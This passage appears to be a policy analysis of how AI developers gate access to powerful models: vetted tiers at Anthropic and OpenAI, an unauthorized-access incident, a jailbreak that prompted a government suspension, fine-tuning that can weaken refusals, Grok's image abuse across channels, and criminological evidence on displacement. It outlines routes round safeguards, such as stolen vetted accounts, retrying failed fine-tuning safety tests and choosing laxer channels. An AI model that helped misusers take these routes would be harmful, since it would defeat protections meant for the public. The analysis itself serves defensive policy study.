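Since June, Anthropic has narrowed the public version's biology blocks and let more people apply for the vetted one. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which led Fable to reroute about 85 percent fewer biology requests in the company's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable now answers far more questions about symptoms and lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 as of August.

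Restrictions on those subjects are hard to loosen because the text of a request often can't show what it is for. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has little evidence of why someone is asking about such a toxin, but a programme that has verified that the user works for a drug company has somewhat more.

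Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Data Science Dojo, a training company, says false alarms fell by 60 percent for cybersecurity and 85 percent for biology. The biology figure matches the one for the August update, so it probably isn't a further improvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

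Anthropic had also begun to offer the model's abilities without direct access to it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes Claude Security, a tool that scans a business's code and now runs on Mythos 5. A customer who receives scan results has fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can ask it anything.

The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic also divided the programme into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). (A red team attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.) Safeguards depend on the tier, and individuals such as independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, according to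 Anthropic's support page.

Version 5.2, released on 9 November, kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two names. Organisations apply for Mythos through the cyber programme or a similar one for life sciences. Anthropic describes the life sciences safeguards as more permissive for biology, whereas in June it had planned to remove them for selected researchers. Fable and Mythos cost the same, so a misuser would not save money by choosing one over the other.

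### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI also sorts users by the work they do. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) set out three levels of access and illustrated them with one published software flaw. With default safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined to write a program demonstrating the flaw. A user with trusted access got the program and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The trusted access version refused to run the program against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, ran it. The main difference between the two models was that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests; their abilities were similar.

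In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. This was days after it had delayed its next model, Astra, because the model reached critical hacking ability in testing, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI measured how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

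| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers and other system-level blocks from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused almost everything on this test because of its training. Someone who stole a Blue account would have gained very little help with the most dangerous work, though more with tasks such as finding flaws in code. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers because OpenAI trained it to refuse less.

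OpenAI has since limited Daybreak Blue further. It tested GPT-6 Astra with looser safeguards under Blue, but Blue users now get Astra with standard safeguards, according to OpenAI's current help page. The company says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to them.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
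| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and reserves it for Red organisations approved specifically for that model. Fewer people can therefore get reduced refusals as the models become more capable.

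### What an approval covers

Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, even for an approved organisation. An administrator has to turn them on for chosen employees or for a particular API project, and in newer products the user also has to turn them on for the request. If a company with 500 employees turns Daybreak on only for the 12 who work in security, a thief who takes over a salesperson's account should get the standard version.

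Approval for one channel doesn't carry over to another. A company has to set up its API projects separately from its ChatGPT and Codex workspace. Some of the same access is available on Amazon Bedrock, but only for two models from the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access, pass it to outsiders or build it into a product for the public, any of which could open a vetted channel to unvetted users.

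Individuals also need stronger account security than ordinary customers. They must verify their identity and use at least one hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the owner is signing in. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The required settings disable passwords and codes sent by text or email, so a thief can't trick the user into giving them away. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest instead that their own login systems resist phishing, which is easier for a large company but means OpenAI relies on the organisation's own statement.

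A hardware key protects a person's login, but software that uses the API relies on a stored key, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires a list of approved network addresses, so a stolen key should fail from any other address. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, and a GPT-6 Cyber project that has zero data retention must use Private Safety Processing, so monitoring over time continues.

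Honest users bear much of the burden of these measures. An individual who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. Security firms that don't get approval are also harmed, though less visibly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, and so which have an advantage over their competitors.

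### The Mythos Preview incident

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model without Anthropic's approval, through a contractor's environment. One member worked for the contractor. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, when the group had been using the model for at least a week.

The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but they don't show everything the group did with the model. The claim that the use was harmless depends on one unnamed person.

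Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. By 28 April, it had reported revoking the access and finding no similar problems. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reports that three people were involved. It concludes that contractors' systems and preview environments are part of the risk when a developer shares a powerful model with partners.

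Vetting the partner companies did not stop this group, because its members never applied. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people in them probably had access. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent.

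Lindner went further and said that if an online forum could get in, China had already gotten in. This is a guess. A state has more resources than three people on a forum, but it may not have had someone inside the contractor.

Monitoring for misuse might not have caught the group, because its requests were apparently ordinary. The developer would have needed to notice that unauthorized people were making them. A hardware key would have made it harder to share a login over the internet, but an insider could still have asked questions on a friend's behalf.

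### The June 2026 directive

Two months later, both versions went offline because of a reported weakness in the public one. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch.

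The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, although the weakness was in safeguards that Mythos 5 didn't have.

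Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. It said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor, already known, and possible to find with other public models without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release any model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

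According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the single exploit. If so, this jailbreak gave a misuser almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. Opus 4.8, the model that would have received the request from Fable's classifiers, could also do both.

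The company had a strong interest in this result. The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so they can't show that the same method would have failed to get more dangerous help. The result has some support from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and developer platform the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. For a few days, some vetted users had Mythos 5 while the public had neither version.

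Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that reveals only what Haiku 4.5 could also produce would score low on the first measure.

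### The cost of getting in

The earlier cost model, which adds price, effort, skill and expected loss, helps compare a vetted version with a public one. The figures here are invented, but they show which of these four matter. Suppose a misuser wants serious help with a cyberattack and has four ways to get it.

| Way in | Price | Effort | Skill | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak the public version | 1 | 60 | 15 | 4 | 80 |
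| Apply for vetted access under a false identity | 1 | 45 | 10 | 40 | 96 |
| Steal a vetted account | 0 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 70 |
| Misuse one's own vetted access | 0 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 45 |

Stealing a vetted account takes a stranger the least effort here, so the vetted version is the weak channel. If hardware keys double the effort of stealing one, the total effort rises to 100, and the public version becomes the easiest way in at 80. The vetted version still refuses fewer requests than the public one, but strangers no longer have a reason to prefer it.

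The vetted version remains by far the weakest channel for an approved user who decides to misuse the model. Better login security doesn't help, because this user already has authorized access. The main deterrent is the risk of losing a career as well as an account, since the developer knows the user's name and employer. That deterrent works only if the developer keeps enough records to catch misuse.

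Total harm depends on how many misusers succeed and how much harm each one can do. Suppose 30 people a year get past the public version's safeguards, but their jailbreaks are narrow, so each person does 1 unit of harm. The vetted version answers nearly everything, so a misuser with access to it does 10 units. Three such misusers would do as much harm as all 30 on the public version.

If one approved user in 10,000 misuses the access each year, a programme with 5,000 users would have one case every two years, or about 5 units of harm a year. With 100,000 users, it would have ten cases and 100 units of harm a year. A vetted version can therefore start as a strong channel and become a weak one as it gains users, even if the checks on each applicant stay equally strict.

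Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers partly deal with this. The tiers open to individuals, who could number in the tens of thousands, relax the safeguards least. If each misuse in such a tier does only 1 unit of harm, 100,000 users would cause 10 units a year instead of 100. The tiers with the fewest restrictions stay small, and each approval gets more scrutiny.

Vetted versions also help defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Attackers can no longer use those vulnerabilities against anyone who has installed the updates. Without a vetted version, a developer would have to refuse this work or loosen the safeguards for everyone. For cybersecurity, a vetted version with strong account security and close monitoring probably lowers total harm, at least while the vetted group is small.

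The case is weaker for biology, because a single success could be catastrophic. If one misuse did 100,000 units of harm, a programme with a one in 1,000 chance each year of admitting such a misuser would add 100 units of expected harm a year. Identity checks may also fail against the most dangerous applicants. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply through a real institute with real scientists, who would pass every identity check. Keeping some biology restrictions even for vetted researchers, as Anthropic's life sciences programme appears to do, is a sensible precaution against such applicants.

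## Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets the customer change the model itself, including the trained refusals that almost every other channel relies on. This differs from a trusted access programme, where the developer decides which safeguards to relax and for whom.

### From training file to finished model

Suppose a travel company wants a model that sorts complaints into its own 12 categories. It labels a few hundred old complaints with the right categories and uploads them as a file. The model's developer then trains a copy of the model until its answers resemble those in the file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends this method for this kind of sorting, specialised translation and answers in a fixed format. OpenAI suggests starting with about 50 examples, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100.

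OpenAI's fine-tuning updates the model's weights, while Google's trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside the original weights. Google Cloud describes the result as a new model that combines the two. Either approach can change which requests the model answers.

Customers can fine-tune a model without supplying the right answers. For preference tuning, they submit pairs of answers and mark the better one. For reinforcement fine-tuning, they submit prompts and a scoring rule. The model then generates many answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes this service for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with scoring rules that customers write.

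The customer gets an address for sending requests to the tuned model, but not its weights. The model stays on the developer's or cloud platform's computers, so the host can still check its traffic and switch it off, which nobody can do with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### How fine-tuning affects refusals

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a developer can't simply lock them while the customer changes the rest. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, according to 2023 research summarised in a policy brief by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The models in that research are now several generations old. OpenAI and Microsoft now test each tuned model before the customer can use it, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

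The customer may not intend any harm. If the travel company's training accidentally weakened the model's refusals and the company then put the model in a public chat window, every visitor would be talking to the weaker version. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could take advantage of this without using the fine-tuning service.

Classifiers outside the model don't depend on the model's refusals. Suppose the model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests and a classifier catches 80 percent of the rest, so one request succeeds. If fine-tuning cuts the model's refusal rate to 50 percent, the classifier reduces the number of successful requests from 50 to ten, which is still ten times as many as before fine-tuning.

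A classifier trained to monitor the original model's internal activity might work less well on a fine-tuned copy.

### Screening the training data

The earliest chance to stop misuse is before training begins. Microsoft described an automatic check of training data in an earlier version of its guidance. If the check finds harmful content, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft may have changed the details since. OpenAI seems to screen files too. In October 2025, a customer posted on the OpenAI Developer Community forum about a job that OpenAI had blocked over an "unsafe training file".

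Screening catches files full of openly harmful answers, and it costs little compared with training a model and then rejecting it. But it checks only the text of the examples, and the developer needs to know how the model behaves after learning from them. Moderation tools failed to flag some of the data in the 2023 research. Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to screen because the customer's file may contain no answers, so the developer would also have to examine the scoring rule.

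Screening can also block legitimate work. A company that wants a model to recognise hate speech has to train it on examples of hate speech, and an automatic check may not be able to tell that training data from data meant to make a model produce hate speech.

### Testing the finished model

A test of the finished model measures its behaviour directly, so it can catch damage that the training data didn't reveal. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft's earlier guidance describes testing the tuned model with simulated conversations, using the same approach as for its base models.

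OpenAI may also measure refusals separately. In May 2026, a customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum about errors in a fine-tuning check called "refusals_v3".

These tests can miss a narrow problem. Suppose a category has 200 test questions and a model fails if it answers more than ten harmfully. If only five questions concern a particular subject, a model can answer all five harmfully and still pass, provided it gives no more than five harmful answers to the rest. OpenAI's guide doesn't give its thresholds. None of its 13 categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, the subjects that worry developers most, although the one for illegal acts may cover part of both.

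The developer also has to repeat the test after every fine-tuning job, because OpenAI and Google let customers train an already tuned model again. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too. This helps the travel company find accidental damage, but a customer who wants a model without refusals has no reason to report that the tuning removed them.

False alarms also happen here. In an October 2025 forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals , previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. A test that gives different results for the same data can delay honest customers, and someone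 intending misuse might pass it by trying again.

### Protection during training and use

Developers can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. A model being tuned to sort complaints would then also be trained to decline harmful requests, which should make accidental damage to its safeguards less likely. This protection is weaker if the customer's examples strongly encourage compliance with harmful requests, or if the safety examples leave out a subject. Too many safety examples could also make the tuned model refuse the customer's ordinary requests. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention this method, and it is unclear whether Google, Amazon or Microsoft uses it.

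Once the model is in use, the host can check its answers. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters for Gemini that work independently of the model, which makes them robust against jailbreaks. That independence should be even more useful with a tuned model, but the document doesn't specify whether the filters cover tuned versions.

The customer sets the safety filters' thresholds for hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. This suits a hospital or a publisher of crime novels, whose harmless text might otherwise set off the filters, but someone planning misuse would choose the loosest setting. The filters that customers can't adjust cover only child sexual abuse material and copied text, so they miss most of the misuse that fine-tuning might make easier.

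Monitoring over time could fill some of this gap. Google Cloud monitors some models more rigorously than others, but it isn't clear what level applies to a tuned Gemini model. OpenAI doesn't allow zero data retention for fine-tuning, so the training file may later show whether a customer weakened a model on purpose.

### Who can fine-tune

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped offering fine-tuning to organisations that hadn't used it before. On 2 July, it also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

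These rules keep out anyone who opens an account to misuse the service, which is most of what vetting would do, but they include no check on what the remaining customers want. A thief could also still take over one of those customers' accounts.

OpenAI may have closed the service for reasons other than safety. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI's email to developers said the newest models have less need of fine-tuning.

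Google's service is much easier to join. *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* is a public exercise in which anyone with a personal Google account and a billing account can train Gemini 3.5 Flash to summarise articles. The training takes about 45 minutes, and the exercise includes no vetting step, although Google may check accounts in ways customers don't see.

Microsoft lets ordinary users in a customer's organisation train a model, but requires someone with an owner's role to deploy it. This can stop a rogue employee or a thief with an ordinary login, but not a dishonest owner.

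### Which models customers can fine-tune

A developer can limit the damage from all these gaps by not offering its strongest models for fine-tuning. A misuser who gets past every other safeguard can then fine-tune only a weaker model, such as an older or smaller one. The drawback is that honest customers have to choose between the best model and one they can fine-tune for their work.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all seem to limit fine-tuning to older or smaller models. OpenAI's remaining self-serve customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which date from April 2025. Google allows fine-tuning of newer models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced full support for fine-tuning three smaller Gemini 3 models in October and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, but the announcements of the Gemini 4 models don't mention fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize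 a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024.

| Company | Models customers can fine-tune | Checks specific to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers only | Tests in 13 categories, and apparently screening of training files |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | No public statement found in its tuning guides |
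| Amazon | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Not covered in its list of models |
| Microsoft | Includes GPT-4o mini | Screening and simulated conversations, in earlier guidance |

The main question about Google is whether it screens training data or tests tuned models for safety. The evaluation in its tuning guide is optional and measures answer quality, such as fluency. Google may well run safety checks that it doesn't describe, but outsiders can't rely on that.

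OpenAI also has a fine-tuning service for reasoning models that use tools. Zi presented it in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, with examples from large businesses. It is unclear whether this service will continue after the self-serve one closes. If it does, a small group of business customers may be able to fine-tune stronger models than those in the table.

Withholding a model works only if every company that offers it does the same. In early 2026, Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and invited them to bring their training data over from OpenAI. New customers had until 31 March to join. Microsoft planned to keep GPT-4o available for fine-tuning until at least the end of September, and to keep fine-tuned copies running until 31 March 2027. People who could no longer fine-tune these models at OpenAI could therefore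 have done so at Microsoft, though this mainly helped those who had joined by the deadline.

### Comparison with the ordinary API

A customer's fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 may lack the refusals that OpenAI trained into the version on its ordinary API. However, the customer has to pass more checks to get that copy and leaves more evidence.

| Safeguard | Ordinary API | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
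| Refusal training | As the developer left it | The customer's training may weaken it |
| Checks before use | On the account | On the account, and at some companies on the data and the finished model |
| Classifiers | Check requests or answers | Can still do so, but Google doesn't say whether its filters apply |
| Records | Some customers have zero data retention | OpenAI doesn't allow zero data retention |
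| Strongest models | Available, with safeguards | Mostly withheld |

Whether a misuser would bother to fine-tune a model depends partly on how often they plan to use it. Suppose each misuse through the ordinary API takes 30 points of effort, 20 of which go to getting past refusals. Preparing a tuned model takes 40 points once, and if tuning removes the refusals completely, each misuse then takes 10. A single misuse would take 50 points with the tuned model, compared with 30 through the ordinary API. The two routes take equal effort at two misuses, and the tuned model takes less from the third onward. Ten misuses would take 140 points instead of 300.

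If the developer's tests block two of every three tuned models, the misuser needs three attempts on average. This raises preparation to 120 points, so fine-tuning becomes worthwhile only from the seventh misuse. That would hardly deter someone who plans hundreds of misuses, unless the developer bans customers after suspicious failures. A classifier discourages heavy users more because it makes every misuse harder. Google also charges 1.5 times the normal price for using a tuned Gemini 3 model, but that is probably too little to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

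The calculation assumes that both channels offer the same model. Today, a misuser would be choosing between a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the ordinary API. Astra is far more capable but has much stronger safeguards. The older model is probably good enough for simple misuse, such as writing abusive messages, but it may not be for difficult work such as a complex cyberattack, even if it never refuses.

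OpenAI's part of this problem will soon shrink, because it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, eight days after new training jobs end. Customers who arrange dedicated capacity may be exempt. Google's part is growing. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in software, so it is presumably capable enough to help an attacker too. It is also the model for which it would be most useful to know whether Google tests tuned copies.

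## Evidence on whether restricting one channel moves misuse to another

Uneven safeguards give misusers a reason to switch channels, but they don't show that anyone switched. Testing for that requires restricting one channel, leaving another open and counting the misuse on both. X came close to this test in January 2026, when it limited what Grok could do to photos on the social network while the separate Grok app and website stayed open.

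### Grok on X and elsewhere

People could ask Grok to alter a photo by tagging its public account on X, which would post the result publicly. They could also use Grok's image tools privately through its app, its website or a chat window inside X. The website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

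In late December, users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photos. Simple requests worked without a jailbreak. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these sexualised women.

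X first responded around 9 January by limiting image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still let people make images without a subscription. On 14 January, X announced that the public account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block such images wherever they were illegal.

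The scope of these rules was unclear. Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that the announcement didn't mention the standalone website. But WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that an X spokesperson understood the location block to cover both the app and the website.

Journalists then tested Grok. WIRED used free accounts on the website. Nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports their results. Desmarais (2026) describes a Euronews journalist's test in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

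| January 2026 | Tester | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | AI Forensics | Public account on X | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half in late December |
| 14–15 | WIRED | Website | Removed clothing from photos of two men |
| 14–16 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| 20 | Euronews | Grok chatbot | Refused one request |
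| 27–28 | Reuters | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |

Grok's success rate in the Reuters tests fell from 82 to 67 percent between the two rounds. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence that xAI had tightened Grok's safeguards.

X had also left a private channel open on its own platform when it restricted the public one. A reporter from The Verge later got Grok to undress photos of himself in X's chat window, as well as in the app and on the website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website didn't ask him for an account.

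xAI eventually changed the app too, under threat of regional bans, but Social Media Today reported that it still let users make fake nudes. Months after the January promises, NBC News found dozens of sexualised Grok images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over one month. In October, the British media regulator Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok and moved its investigation of X into the stage where it decides whether the company broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

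### A gap without a count

The tests are good evidence that the private channels allowed images that the public account had mostly stopped making. They don't show that anyone moved to them, because nobody outside the company could count images on the app or website before and after the change. Conger and colleagues could count the public account's images only because it posted them on X.

On 7 January, before X restricted anything, WIRED and AI Forensics reported that explicit images were already on Grok's website. On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity. Without a similar sample from early January, there is no way to tell whether these users came from X that week or had been using spicy mode since August.

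Even the fall on X is hard to attribute to the restrictions. According to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, a week before the first limit. The craze was already fading, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. AI Forensics measured its drop to under 10 percent on 13 and 14 January, before the new rule could have had much effect. The limit to subscribers, or unannounced safeguards on X, must explain most of that drop.

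Private images also cause a different kind of harm from public ones. About 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok's account in the AI Forensics sample were replies to other people's posts, so a victim and her followers could see the altered photo under her original. An image made on the website doesn't appear there unless someone uploads it, but the website's images were much more explicit. If every user had moved to the website, public humiliation would probably have fallen and the number of pornographic fakes risen, and a count of images would not have shown either change.

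AI Forensics suggests "regulatory arbitrage" as a reason the company restricted Grok on X first. The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on X as a very large platform, but it didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. The company, like the misuser, could therefore benefit from the gap, by satisfying a regulator on one channel while keeping the feature on another.

In January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to online groups whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free tool that ran on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. OpenAI said that ChatGPT and its own API declined requests that named a public figure. Microsoft then strengthened Designer's filters. The groups' advice suggests that members had compared tools and picked an easy one. This is stronger evidence of deliberate choice than anything in the Grok tests, but it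 doesn't show how many people had tried ChatGPT first or where they went after Microsoft's change.

### When a deepfake website closed

The best attempt to measure whether misuse moves is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which studies websites where people share sexual deepfakes, not AI models. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. A week later, one of the largest sites for them shut down after losing a key supplier. The paper examines what happened on three other sites over 48 weeks.

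They used a method called synthetic control. On each site, they found the weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography that best matched the deepfake section's activity before the law passed. They then used this mix to predict the deepfake section's activity without the law and the closure. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted activity.

| Section | Change per week, compared with prediction |
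|---|---|
| First site, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors |
| Second site, AI-generated images | 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors |
| Anonymous message board, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

To check whether chance could explain these changes, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the one affected. The sections in the table always diverged most from their predictions. But the message board had only ten sections available for this comparison, so this result would occur by chance one time in ten. On the second site, the sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. Some users may just have relabeled their posts.

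Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Their figures clearly show that activity on those sites didn't fall, but are weaker evidence that it moved there from the closed site. The closed site had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week. The first site alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts. Even if the closed site was much busier near its end, its posts probably couldn't account for the whole increase, so much of it must have come from new activity.

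Better AI tools may have caused some of that growth. They would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornography used for the prediction, so their effect would be counted as an effect of the law. The increase on the first site also began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British one that took effect around then. They couldn't track individual users from the closed site to the others, so they couldn't confirm whether those users had moved.

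They do cite other cases where online activity resumed on other sites. In 2018, US laws against sex trafficking led two large advertising sites to close, and within months sites outside US jurisdiction had more advertisements and visitors. The deepfake site itself had opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for the same material.

### What criminologists have measured

Criminologists have studied for decades whether blocked offenders go elsewhere, mostly for burglary, theft and other offences tied to a place. The main review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder to commit.

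Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations and found 102 that allowed some check on displacement. Many checked in more than one way, for example by looking at both nearby streets and other types of crime, which gave 574 observations. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where a measure also protects targets it doesn't cover. For example, cameras in one car park may also deter theft in the car park next door.

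Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. In 13 studies, they could compare how much crime moved nearby with how much the measure prevented. When crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measure still reduced crime overall.

The 26 percent figure is the share of checks that found any sign of crime moving, however small, not the share of blocked crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement nearby, so they could miss a burglar who drove to another town or switched to fraud.

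Diffusion could occur because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. A thief who hears that police are watching a neighbourhood may also avoid the surrounding streets. Similarly, someone who reads that "Grok has stopped undressing people" may never check whether the rule covers the website.

A change to the gas supply in British homes provides a clearer measure of substitution, although it concerns suicide rather than crime. Household gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers replaced it with gas that contained almost none, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries.

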